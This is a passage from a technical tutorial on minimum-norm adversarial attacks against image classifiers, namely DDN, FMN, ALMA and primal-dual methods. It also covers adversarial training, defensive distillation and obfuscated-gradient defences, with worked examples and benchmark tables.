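With 100 iterations, DDN was 200 to 600 times faster. Its changes were 4% longer on MNIST, 3% shorter on CIFAR-10 and 18% shorter on ImageNet, where it failed to fool the classifier on 0.4% of the images. Running ten times as many iterations shortened the changes by only 2% to 6%.

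DDN's lead on ImageNet is less certain than it looks, because Carlini and Wagner had reached a distance of 0.32 on the same network, with other images, by trying 100 target classes per image. DeepFool also had a lower median distance on ImageNet (0.27) than DDN with 1,000 iterations (0.32), though its mean was higher. Rounding may be part of the reason, since it affects changes this small the most. Rony and colleagues rounded DDN's images to whole pixel levels and describe no such step for the other attacks.

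Targeted attacks gave similar results on the two smaller datasets. For the hardest target on MNIST, the average L2 change was 2.535 for DDN with 1,000 iterations and 2.537 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.405 and 0.391, respectively.

The advantage of a radius over a penalty is clearest in short runs. With 100 iterations to reach the hardest target on MNIST, DDN succeeded for every image. With the same number of iterations, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded for 70% of images when it divided them among four values of c, and for 32% with a single fixed c. Rony and colleagues had tuned Carlini and Wagner's attack for these short runs on each dataset, while DDN used the same settings throughout.

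DDN also found closer examples than Carlini and Wagner's attack on the MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial images, with a mean L2 distance of 1.84 against 2.08. Keeping the closest example for each image from DDN, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and DeepFool lowered the mean to 1.69, so no single attack found the closest example for every image.

### Training on DDN's images

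DDN needs only 100 gradient computations, so it is fast enough to run during training. Rony and colleagues ran it on each training image, scaled the change down if it exceeded a maximum length (2.4 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10), and trained the network to classify the altered image correctly. To save time on CIFAR-10, they trained on ordinary images for 200 passes through the data, then on adversarial images for 30 more.

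Madry and colleagues trained on the highest-loss images that a fixed-budget attack could find. Rony and colleagues instead train on the closest misclassified images their attack finds, which pushes the decision boundary away from each training image at the point where the two are nearest. They acknowledge that their method lacks the theoretical guarantees of the Madry defence, but argue that those guarantees depend on finding the true worst case, which attacks only approximate.

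They measured robust accuracy using the closest result from Carlini and Wagner's attack, DeepFool and DDN:

| Dataset and L2 budget | Ordinary training | Madry defence | DDN training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.5 | 40.8% | 67.3% | 87.2% |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 9.2% | 38.6% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 0.1% | 56.1% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0% | 24.4% | 39.9% |

The DDN-trained networks were also slightly more accurate on unaltered images, at 99.0% against 98.5% on MNIST and 89.0% against 87.3% on CIFAR-10. However, Pintor and colleagues describe the Madry networks as trained on L∞ attacks, whereas the DDN networks were trained for L2 changes. Because the norms differ, the table can't show that training on the closest error is better than training on the highest loss. Some of the changes that fooled the DDN-trained MNIST network altered the digit itself, for example turning a 0 into a recognisable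 6.

The attack also did well in the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where entrants couldn't see the models they were attacking. Rony and colleagues came first in untargeted attacks and third in both targeted attacks and robust models.

Robust training has since improved well beyond these results. Pintor and colleagues give 66.4% as the best independent estimate of the DDN-trained CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5. At the same budget, the leading network in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, has 84.97% robust accuracy, with 95.54% ordinary accuracy. It dates from 2023 and comes from work on using image-generating diffusion models to improve adversarial training. Even training for L∞ now gives more L2 robustness than DDN training did in 2018. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, one network trained for L∞ had 70.3%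 robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5.

### The Fast Minimum-Norm attack

DDN starts every search from the same radius, updates it by the same percentage throughout, and handles only the L2 norm. Pintor and colleagues changed all three in their Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN). It also uses the margin instead of cross-entropy, because the margin is less prone to flat regions. At each iteration, FMN computes the margin g and its gradient at the current image, then does the following:

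1. If the network is still right and FMN hasn't found an error yet, estimate the distance to the boundary and set the radius to ε = ‖δ‖₂ + g(x + δ) / ‖∇g(x + δ)‖₂.
2. If the network is right but FMN has found an error before, multiply ε by 1 + γ.
3. If the network is wrong, save δ if it is the shortest success so far. Then multiply ε by 1 − γ, or set it to the length of the shortest success if that is smaller.
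4. Move δ a distance α against the gradient of the margin. If δ is now longer than ε, shorten it to ε, and clip the image to the pixel range.
5. Reduce both α and γ along a cosine curve.

Step 1 estimates the distance with DeepFool's linear formula. In the linear example, the formula gives 2/5 = 0.4, so FMN reaches the boundary in one iteration, whereas DDN needed 20 to get its radius below 0.4. Under Pintor and colleagues' strict definition, the tie at the boundary doesn't yet count as an error, and the formula would keep FMN there indefinitely. An exact tie is unlikely on a network.

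On the curved example, FMN's first change is the same as DeepFool's, (0.25, −0.25), with length 0.354. DeepFool stops there, but FMN continues. With 100 iterations, an initial α of 1 and an initial γ of 0.05, its next four changes have lengths 0.336, 0.319, 0.303 and 0.288, and all of them fool the model. After five iterations, FMN is within 3% of the minimum of 0.280, because its large steps have turned the change almost exactly in the right direction.

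FMN can also start from a misclassified image. It then first runs ten steps of binary search between that image and the original to find a point close to the boundary.

### Choosing how fast to shrink

Pintor and colleagues tried initial values of 0.05 and 0.3 for γ and reduced it to 0.0001 by the end of a run. By then the radius changes by 0.01% per step, compared with 5% in DDN.

Shrinking the radius too quickly can take the search out of the misclassified region. In the curved example, the first success is at 0.354, and a cut of 30% would reduce the radius to 0.247. The nearest error is 0.280 away, so no change of that length can fool the model. FMN would have to enlarge the radius before it could succeed again, which takes one iteration here. On a network whose errors lie in several separate regions, the gradient may meanwhile turn the change towards a different region, possibly one further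 away. DDN and FMN both keep their best result, so cutting too far wastes iterations but doesn't make the final answer worse.

Shrinking the radius too slowly can also leave it too large when the run ends, and the decay of γ makes this worse. In a 100-iteration run that starts with γ = 0.05, the last 20 updates can shrink the radius by only about 3% in total. If FMN finds a much better direction that late, the run ends before the radius can shrink enough to take full advantage of it. Pintor and colleagues therefore say that convergence needs both a small final step size and enough iterations.

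The first radius matters less, because if the estimate is far too large, step 3 reduces it to the length of the first change that fools the classifier. *HO-FMN* (2024), a later version that tunes the attack's settings, starts with no limit on the radius so that the first steps can search without that constraint.

### Four norms

FMN works for L0, L1, L2 and L∞. Pintor and colleagues say that DDN's rule of rescaling every change to exactly ε poorly suits sparse changes, because it stops the attack from exploring nearby points. FMN instead shortens a change only when it is longer than ε. For L0, where ε is the number of values that may change, it keeps the ε largest entries of δ and sets the rest to zero.

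FMN estimates the distance differently for each norm. For L1, it divides the margin by the largest absolute entry of the gradient, and for L∞, by the sum of the absolute entries. In the linear example, these estimates are 2/4 = 0.5 and 2/7 ≈ 0.286, the same as the minimum distances in the first section.

Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives median L2 distances for untargeted attacks after 1,000 forward passes, with one group of settings for all the images:

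| Network | Carlini and Wagner | FAB | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 1.63 | 1.54 | 1.47 | 1.61 |
| MNIST, Madry defence | 5.15 | 1.59 | 2.01 | 1.42 |
| MNIST, DDN training | 3.71 | 2.81 | 2.62 | 2.61 |
| MNIST, trained for provable L∞ robustness | – | 16.30 | 1.15 | 1.56 |
| CIFAR-10, Madry defence | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ training with extra data | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
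| CIFAR-10, DDN training | 0.99 | 1.06 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

DDN and FMN perform similarly on most of these networks, but each clearly beats the other on one of the robust MNIST networks. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hinder FMN's first steps on some of the networks. When they chose the best of 10 to 16 runs separately for each image, FMN had the lowest or joint lowest median on six of the seven networks. The limit of 1,000 passes puts Carlini and Wagner's attack at a disadvantage, because it normally uses far more.

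DDN and FMN are also similar in speed. On the Madry CIFAR-10 network, a query took 24 milliseconds with DDN, 25 with FMN, 26 with Carlini and Wagner's attack and 84 with FAB. On the Madry MNIST network, FMN came within 10% of its final distance after 94 queries, DDN after 136 and Carlini and Wagner's attack after 799. These counts measure how quickly an attack approaches its own final distance, which may be well above the smallest possible.

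FMN's advantage was much larger for L0 and L1. On the Madry MNIST network, its median L1 distance was 4.18, compared with 49.83 for the Brendel and Bethge attack and 225.7 for FAB. The Brendel and Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary towards the original. For L0, FMN changed 33 pixels, while the Brendel and Bethge attack changed 152. These figures again come from using the same settings for all images, and the gaps were far smaller with separate settings for each image. For L∞, the Brendel and Bethge attack did slightly better than FMN on this network.

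On two ImageNet networks, with an L2 budget of 0.15, FMN fooled the classifier on about 66% of images, compared with 61% to 62% for projected gradient descent, a fixed-budget attack. FMN also lowered the estimated robust accuracy of the DDN-trained CIFAR-10 network from 66.4% to 65.5%, although the new estimate used only 1,000 images.

### An adaptive radius inside a fixed-budget attack

Scionis and colleagues started instead with Auto-Projected Gradient Descent (APGD), a strong fixed-budget attack that adjusts its own step size, and made its radius adaptive. The new version, APGDmin, searches for the smallest change in a single run.

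It borrows most of its radius updates from FMN. It sets the first radius from the linear estimate, then shrinks the radius towards the length of the best change so far after a success and enlarges it after a failure. The size of these updates decays along a cosine curve. It takes steps the same way as APGD and also keeps APGD's series of checkpoints, at which it can halve the step size and restart from the best adversarial example.

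APGDmin also scales its step size with the radius. If the radius falls from 0.40 to 0.38, a step of 0.10 becomes 0.095. DDN and FMN reduce their steps on a fixed schedule regardless of the radius, so DDN can spend most of a CIFAR-10 run taking steps longer than the change itself. The restarts help when the radius has shrunk too far, because they return the search to a point known to be misclassified.

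APGDmin works for L1, L2 and L∞, and it can use either cross-entropy or a version of the margin that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Scionis and colleagues combined L2 attacks under a total budget of 4,000 queries, and their selection procedure gave 1,600 to APGDmin and none to DDN or FMN. The procedure chooses attacks for what they add to the others, so DDN and FMN may still do well when run alone. The remaining 2,400 queries went to attacks that return to a misclassification penalty but adjust its weight during the run.

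## Faster search by learning the penalty during the run: augmented Lagrangian and primal-dual attacks

ALMA and PDGD are the two attacks that used those 2,400 queries. Like Carlini and Wagner's attack, both minimise a weighted sum of the distance and a misclassification term, but they adjust the weight at every step of a single run.

### The Lagrange multiplier

In constrained optimisation, the correct weight has a name, the Lagrange multiplier, usually written λ. The Lagrangian is the objective plus λ times the constraint. For the smallest L2 change, it is

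L(δ, λ) = ‖δ‖₂² + λ g(x + δ)

where g is the margin. Let δ be the shortest change that reaches the decision boundary, and suppose that the boundary is smooth there and that no pixel is at its limit. Then some λ satisfies four optimality conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions:

1. 2δ + λ∇g(x + δ) = 0. The distance term pulls the image back towards x exactly as hard as the misclassification term pushes it away.
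2. g(x + δ) ≤ 0. The change succeeds.
3. λ ≥ 0. The misclassification term never rewards a larger margin.
4. λ g(x + δ) = 0. If λ is positive, the change ends exactly on the boundary.

In the linear example, the gradient has length 5 and the shortest change has length 0.4, so the first condition requires 2 × 0.4 = λ × 5, which gives λ = 0.16. In the curved example, the shortest change is (0.25, −0.125) and the gradient at its end is (−2, 1), which gives λ = 0.25. In both examples, λ equals the smallest c with which Carlini and Wagner's attack reaches the boundary, so the attack's outer search for c finds the multiplier by trial and error.

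*Where Paths Split* (2026) uses the same derivation to find the smallest change to a language model's internal activations that meets one linear condition. It minimises half the squared distance, which would halve the multiplier in the linear example to 0.08.

An attack can adjust λ as it runs instead of fixing it in advance. It raises λ while the network still classifies the input correctly and lowers λ once the network misclassifies the input.

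### Why the plain Lagrangian is not enough

Suppose that the margin falls slowly at first and then faster, so that at distance s along some line it is 2 − 12.5s². The boundary is again 0.4 away. The Lagrangian along this line is

s² + λ(2 − 12.5s²)

No value of λ makes s = 0.4 the unique minimum of the Lagrangian. If λ is below 0.08, the minimum is at s = 0, so the image never moves. If λ is above 0.08, the Lagrangian keeps falling as s grows, so the search runs far past the boundary. If λ is exactly 0.08, the Lagrangian has the same value for every s.

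An augmented Lagrangian replaces the straight term λg with a curved penalty P, which gets steeper as the margin rises and flatter as it falls below zero. ALMA uses this one, where d is the margin and ρ, the penalty parameter, controls how sharply the penalty bends:

P(d) = λd + λρd² + ρ²d³/6 if d ≥ 0
P(d) = λd / (1 − ρd) if d < 0

The slope of P at d = 0 is λ for any ρ, so the optimality conditions still hold with the same multiplier. With this penalty and λ = 0.08, the objective in the example above has a single minimum, at exactly s = 0.4.

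The slope of P also provides the next multiplier. After minimising the objective for the current λ, the standard method replaces λ with the slope of P at the margin it has reached. On the linear example, starting from λ = 1 with ρ fixed at 1, this gives:

| Round | λ | Length of the best change | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.606 | −1.03 |
| 2 | 0.242 | 0.436 | −0.18 |
| 3 | 0.174 | 0.407 | −0.035 |
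| 4 | 0.163 | 0.401 | −0.007 |
| 5 | 0.161 | 0.4003 | −0.001 |

λ stops changing only when it equals the slope of P, which happens only on the boundary. Carlini and Wagner's search uses only whether an attempt succeeded, but these updates also use the size of the margin to determine how far λ moves.

### ALMA

Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, found the standard method too slow for attacks, because each round needs its own minimisation and a rule for when to end it. Their Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks (ALMA) takes a single step per round:

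1. Start at the original image with λ = 1 and ρ = 1.
2. Compute the scaled margin d, described below, at the current image.
3. Compute the slope of P at d. Set λ to a weighted average of its old value and this slope.
4. Compute the gradient of the distance plus P(d), take a step against it, and clip the image to the pixel range.
5. Every ten iterations, check progress. If no image has fooled the network yet and d has not fallen by at least 5% since the last check, multiply ρ by 1.2.
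6. After a fixed number of iterations, return the closest image that fooled the network.

The averaging in step 3 prevents sudden jumps in λ. With λ = ρ = 1 and d = 1, the slope of P is 3.5, so an unsmoothed update would raise λ from 1 to 3.5 in one step. With a weight of 0.9 on the old value, λ rises only to 1.25. On one MNIST image, λ repeatedly spiked without smoothing and the attack ended with a change of length 2.13, compared with 1.71 with smoothing. Rony and colleagues used a weight of 0.9 for runs of 1,000 iterations but 0.5 for runs of 100, where heavy smoothing would leave λ too little time to adjust.

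Step 5 helps searches that are stuck. A larger ρ makes the penalty steeper on the wrong side of the boundary, which makes success more likely but tends to enlarge the final change. This tradeoff also influenced the choice of P. Another penalty had done slightly better in a general comparison of augmented Lagrangian methods, but it raised λ more slowly, so the attack took longer to succeed and ρ grew instead.

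The scaled margin is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein introduced with AutoAttack. ALMA uses it with the sign reversed, so that negative values mean success:

d = (logit of the correct class − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For logits of 4, 2 and 1, with the first class correct, d is (4 − 2)/(4 − 1) = 0.67. Multiplying all the logits by 7 leaves d unchanged, but it raises the ordinary margin from 2 to 14 and reduces the multiplier that margin requires by a factor of 7. With the DLR, the same starting values of λ and ρ can therefore suit networks with logits on very different scales. The ratio is at most 1. It needs at least three classes, so the linear example used the ordinary margin. For targeted attacks, Rony and colleagues use the largest other logit minus the target's as the numerator, and in the denominator they replace the third-largest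 logit with the average of the third- and fourth-largest.

ALMA also chooses a step size for each image. The first step moves an L2 distance of 0.1. The step size stays constant until the attack first succeeds, then shrinks to a hundredth of its initial value, so the attack searches more widely before it starts refining its result.

Two attacks from 2019 had already used Lagrange multipliers, but for a different constraint. They split the perturbation into two copies and used the multipliers to make the copies agree. To push the classifier toward a mistake, they still used Carlini and Wagner's penalty.

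### ALMA's distances and cost

Rony and colleagues compared the attacks on the full MNIST test set and on 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives median L2 distances. DDN and FMN ran for 1,000 iterations, and Carlini and Wagner's attack ran for up to 10,000 iterations at each of nine values of c:

| Network | Carlini and Wagner | DDN | FMN | ALMA, 100 iterations | ALMA, 1,000 iterations |
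|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 1.35 | 1.37 | 1.39 | 1.38 | 1.32 |
| MNIST, DDN training | 2.69 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.68 | 2.59 |
| MNIST, L∞ adversarial training | 2.28 | 1.91 | 1.99 | 1.74 | 1.55 |
| MNIST, trained for provable L∞ robustness | – | 0.97 | 1.34 | 4.96 | 1.26 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ adversarial training | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
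| CIFAR-10, L2 adversarial training | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet, three networks combined | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

With 1,000 iterations, ALMA fooled every network on every image and had the lowest or joint lowest median in all but one row. It used 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes per image, while Carlini and Wagner's attack used about 67,000 to 90,000 of each. On the provably robust MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on only 2.6% of images, too few to have a median.

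ALMA's weakest results are also on that network. DDN's median there was 23% lower than ALMA's, although DDN failed on 0.7% of the images. ALMA's median on the network was 4.96 after 100 iterations and 1.26 after 1,000, which is why Rony and colleagues advise against short runs.

APGD, a fixed-budget attack, sometimes found slightly smaller changes than ALMA when a binary search was used to choose the radius. Its median was 1.31 on the ordinary MNIST network and 0.91 on the L2-trained CIFAR-10 network, but it needed about 13 and 6 times as many passes as ALMA. On the L∞-trained MNIST network, its median was 3.36, more than twice ALMA's.

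ALMA doesn't depend on the geometry of L2, so users can replace L2 with another differentiable distance. DDN and FMN need a way to shorten a change to a given radius, which is harder for perceptual distances. Rony and colleagues tested ALMA with CIEDE2000, a measure of how different two colours look, and with LPIPS. They compared it with versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack that were adapted to the same distances and used roughly five to seven times as many forward passes. ALMA found smaller changes in three of the four comparisons, all except LPIPS on CIFAR-10.

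### Primal-dual attacks

Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, describe the search as a game between two players. One changes the image to minimise the Lagrangian, and the other changes the weight to maximise it, which penalises the first player for failing to fool the network. The perturbation is the primal variable, and the weight, also called the multiplier, is the dual variable.

For the L2 norm, their primal-dual gradient descent attack (PDGD) minimises

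(1 − β)‖δ‖₂ + β log(1 + exp(g(x + δ)))

where β lies between 0 and 1. The logarithmic term is a smooth stand-in for misclassification, much like Carlini and Wagner's f₇. Each iteration does the following:

1. Take one step with Adam to reduce this objective, and clip the image to the pixel range.
2. If the network is still right, raise β. If it is wrong, lower β.
3. Save the change if it is the shortest success so far.

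Step 2 uses the network's actual decision because only that determines whether the attack has succeeded. The printed formula for this update would raise the weight after a success, but the accompanying text describes the rule given here. The update multiplies the weights instead of adding to them, which keeps them positive. Like ALMA, PDGD smooths the weight by averaging it over recent iterations.

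In the linear example, the objective has its minimum on the boundary when β is 2/7, or about 0.286. The ratio β/(1 − β) is then 0.4, which differs from the earlier multiplier of 0.16 because PDGD uses the unsquared distance and a different loss.

PDGD's updates resemble DDN's, since both depend only on success or failure. DDN adjusts the length of the change directly, whereas PDGD adjusts how strongly the objective favours a short change, so the length can settle more gradually.

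### The proximal step

Gradient descent works less well when the norm has kinks, as L1 and L∞ do. For smooth convex functions, its error after T steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/T. With kinks, the guaranteed rate drops to 1/√T, so reducing the error tenfold can take 100 times as many steps instead of 10 times as many.

Primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD) handles the loss and the norm separately. It first takes a gradient step on the loss alone, which gives a provisional change v. It then picks the change u that minimises

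τ‖u‖ + ½‖u − v‖₂²

where τ is the step size times the weight on the norm. This is the proximal step. It makes the norm smaller without moving far from v, and for the common norms it has a simple formula. It also restores the 1/T rate for convex problems. With v = (−0.3, −0.4) and τ = 0.1, it has these effects:

| Norm | What the proximal step does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | shortens the whole change by τ | (−0.24, −0.32) |
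| L1 | moves every entry towards zero by τ | (−0.2, −0.3) |
| L∞ | reduces only the largest entries | (−0.3, −0.3) |

Under L1, the proximal step sets entries smaller than τ to zero, which produces sparse changes. Under L0, it keeps the large entries unchanged and sets the rest to zero. L2 doesn't need the proximal step because the norm is non-differentiable only at δ = 0, and the attack starts from a random change rather than from zero.

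### What the primal-dual attack found

Matyasko and Chau tested their attacks on 1,000 images per dataset. Each run took 500 iterations, and they improved the best result from several random starts with another 500. These are the average L2 distances:

| Network | Carlini and Wagner | DDN | FAB, 100 restarts | Primal-dual, 10 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
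| MNIST, trained against L∞ changes | 2.08 | 1.71 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| MNIST, trained against L2 changes | 2.34 | 2.29 | 2.25 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.213 | 0.211 | 0.206 | 0.204 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ changes | 0.728 | 0.751 | 0.715 | 0.699 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 changes | 0.712 | 0.738 | 0.698 | 0.685 |

The primal-dual attack found the closest examples in every row, though usually by a small margin. It was also much faster than FAB, taking 122 seconds versus 2,974 on MNIST and 1,157 versus 20,590 on CIFAR-10.

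The comparison with DDN is less even, because DDN had no restarts. On CIFAR-10, the primal-dual attack took seven times as long as DDN to find changes that were 3% to 7% shorter. On the ordinary MNIST network, the primal-dual attack's lead at an L2 budget of 1 came entirely from restarts. Robust accuracy was 46.8% against DDN, 47.7% against the primal-dual attack with one start, and 45.3% with ten. On the L∞-trained MNIST network, however, the gap between 1.11 and 1.71 is large, and the primal-dual attack took half as long as DDN, which Matyasko and Chau ran for 10,000 iterations.

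The gains were often larger for other norms. On the L∞-trained MNIST network, the attack with 100 restarts reached an average L1 distance of 2.32, a third less than FAB's 3.48.

### Without convexity

The convergence rates for gradient and proximal steps assume convex functions, but a network's margin isn't convex. Satisfying the optimality conditions also doesn't guarantee that a change is the shortest. When a boundary bulges towards the image in two places, the closest point on each bulge satisfies all four conditions with its own multiplier λ, so an attack can satisfy them and still return the longer change.

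Both attacks also depart from the textbook methods. ALMA updates λ long before it has minimised the objective for the current λ. In PDGD, the two players optimise different functions, one using the smooth loss and the other the classifier's actual decision, so Matyasko and Chau can rely only on a weaker form of equilibrium than the usual one.

In the experiments, these attacks sometimes missed the minimum. On the provably robust MNIST network, DDN had a lower median distance than ALMA, so ALMA returned unnecessarily long changes for many images. On the L∞-trained MNIST network, going from 10 to 100 restarts reduced the primal-dual attack's average distance from 1.11 to 1.06, so the best of ten starts often did not find the closest error.

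They still perform well in practice. Cinà and colleagues scored attacks by how close they came to the best result of any attack on each image, with 100% for a perfect match. When each attack had about 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes, the scores on one network were 98.9% for ALMA, 98% for DDN without rounding, 97.9% for PDGD, about 97.5% for FMN and 96% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. On another network, ALMA again narrowly led PDGD, with 98.4% to 96.8%.

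### Attacks with many constraints

Later work has mostly extended the method to problems with more constraints. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) attacks networks that label every pixel of an image, so fooling the network everywhere can involve millions of constraints. Its attack, ALMA prox, gives each constraint its own multiplier and penalty parameter. With a single weight for all the pixels, the attack would keep trying to fool the network on pixels it already gets wrong. ALMA prox uses a proximal step to minimise the L∞ norm.

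*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) also gives each constraint its own multiplier. Its attack starts the multipliers near zero, updates them after every gradient step, and adjusts the penalty parameters at regular intervals.

*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) adds a dual variable, with one entry per input value, to existing attacks. At each step, the original attack still chooses a direction to cause an error, and the dual variable corrects that direction to account for a limit on the L1 norm of the change.

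## What a distance found by an attack proves about robustness

The distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum, and a failed attack gives no bound. A failed attack can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Defensive distillation stopped nearly all the attacks its designers tried, but later attacks broke it.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation trains one network to reproduce another's probabilities, which carry more information than a bare label, for example that a particular 7 looks a little like a 1. Papernot and colleagues turned this into a defence by adding a temperature T to softmax:

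pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ/T) / (exp(Z₁/T) + … + exp(Zₘ/T))

At T = 1, this is the ordinary softmax. At T = 100, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give nearly equal probabilities of 0.339, 0.332 and 0.329, instead of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network at temperature T.
2. Run it on the training images at temperature T and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, also at temperature T.
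4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

Training on probabilities was meant to reduce overfitting and so remove the blind spots that some researchers blamed for adversarial examples. In the original tests on MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

Carlini and Wagner trained their own distilled networks at T = 100, using the same designs as their ordinary ones. Their L2 attack succeeded on every image, at these mean distances:

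| Dataset and target class | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 1.36 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, random | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, hardest | 2.60 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. That understates the CIFAR-10 result, where the average distance for random targets rose by about 80%, compared with 25% on MNIST. However, the distances for both the original and distilled networks are only upper bounds on the true minimum. Distillation may have moved the boundary away from the images, or the attack may have come less close to the minimum on the distilled network, and we can't tell which from the distances alone. Either way, the distilled CIFAR-10 network was still easy to fool. The average distance to the easiest wrong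 class was 0.36, below the budget of 0.5 that benchmarks commonly use for this dataset.

Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The older Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) succeeded less often as the temperature rose, just as in the original tests. But the mean distance their L2 attack found had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature therefore made JSMA fail more often without making the network measurably harder to fool.

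### Why the earlier attacks failed

During training, the distilled network divides its logits by 100 before softmax, so it learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. At temperature 1, those logits enter softmax undivided. Carlini and Wagner measured the sum of the absolute logits, which averaged 5.8 on the ordinary network and 482 on the distilled one.

Multiplying both logits by 100 in the linear example shows the effect. The boundary stays 0.4 away from (0.8, 0.9), but the margin at that point rises from 2 to 200, and the second class's probability p drops to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The usual 32-bit format stores p as zero because the smallest positive number it can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The slope of p along the shortest path, 500p(1 − p), then also becomes zero, so an attack that follows it never moves, even though the slope of the margin is 500 everywhere.

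Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS method stopped working for this reason. It worked again when Carlini and Wagner gave it their margin-based loss, and dividing the logits by T before softmax would also have restored its gradients. Carlini and Wagner say DeepFool also failed because the gradient of the network's final probabilities was almost always zero. Running DeepFool on the logits would have avoided the problem, because its steps don't change when all the logits are multiplied by 100.

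JSMA failed even when it used the logits. It gives equal weight to equal changes in any logit, although raising a very unlikely class's logit by 10 barely affects the probabilities. JSMA therefore won't change a pixel if doing so raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15. Larger logits make this flaw worse. The fast gradient sign method also had zero gradients, but dividing the logits by T didn't make it work, and Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain why.

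### Testing a defence with transferred images

Carlini and Wagner proposed a second test that needs no gradients from the defended network. An attacker can train an ordinary network, attack that instead, and try the resulting images on the defended one. They argue that a secure defence must stop this attack. Distillation failed the test. With κ = 40, every image they made to fool an ordinary MNIST network also fooled the distilled one.

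A transferred image that fools the defended network gives a valid upper bound on that network's minimum distance, but the bound is usually loose because a higher κ pushes the image further past the first network's boundary. The test is better at exposing a failed direct attack, because if that attack finds nothing and a transferred image with a change of similar size fools the network, the direct attack has missed an error.

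### Obfuscated gradients

Distillation's zero gradients turned out to be an early case of a common problem. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven of them made gradients useless to an attacker without removing the nearby errors. The paper describes three ways in which this happens and an attack for each:

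| Problem | Cause | How to attack anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | an operation without a usable derivative, or numerical instability | run the operation normally in the forward pass, but use a smooth approximation of it in the backward pass |
| Stochastic gradients | random changes to the input or the network | average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | a very long chain of computation, such as an optimisation loop inside the defence | change variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop |

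A defence can remove the gradient without removing the errors. Suppose the model in the linear example rounds both inputs to the nearest tenth before classifying them. A tiny change to the input then usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient-based attack stays at (0.8, 0.9). But an input just below (0.55, 0.65) in both coordinates rounds to (0.5, 0.6), where the margin is −0.1. That input is only about 0.354 from (0.8, 0.9), so the defence has brought the nearest error closer than the original 0.4.

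The attack on shattered gradients ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient, so it moves in the direction opposite to (3, 4), as it would on the undefended model. It finds a misclassified point at a distance of about 0.417. This is 18% longer than the minimum, but it still shows that the defence doesn't work.

Using these methods, Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven defences and partly broke the seventh. One of the six transformed ImageNet images before classification, for instance by replacing small patches with patches from clean images. Its strongest versions had a reported accuracy of over 60% under L2 attack, which the new attack reduced to zero. Another defence re-encoded each pixel as a row of ones and zeros and trained on adversarial images. Its robust accuracy for L∞ changes of up to 0.031 fell from a reported 80% to 30%. The same training had given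 better results without the encoding. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their claimed robustness.

They also list signs that an attack is failing:

- A single gradient step works better than many steps.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient-based attack misses.
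- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on distance doesn't succeed every time.

The last sign is the easiest to check with a minimum-norm attack. With no limit on distance, an attack could replace a picture of a whale with one of a turtle, so a success rate below 100% means the attack is at fault. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on only 2.6% of images on the provably robust MNIST network in the previous section, so we can learn almost nothing about the network from that result. A 100% success rate doesn't show that an attack works well, because the changes it finds may still be much larger than necessary.

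### Comparing an attack with proven minima

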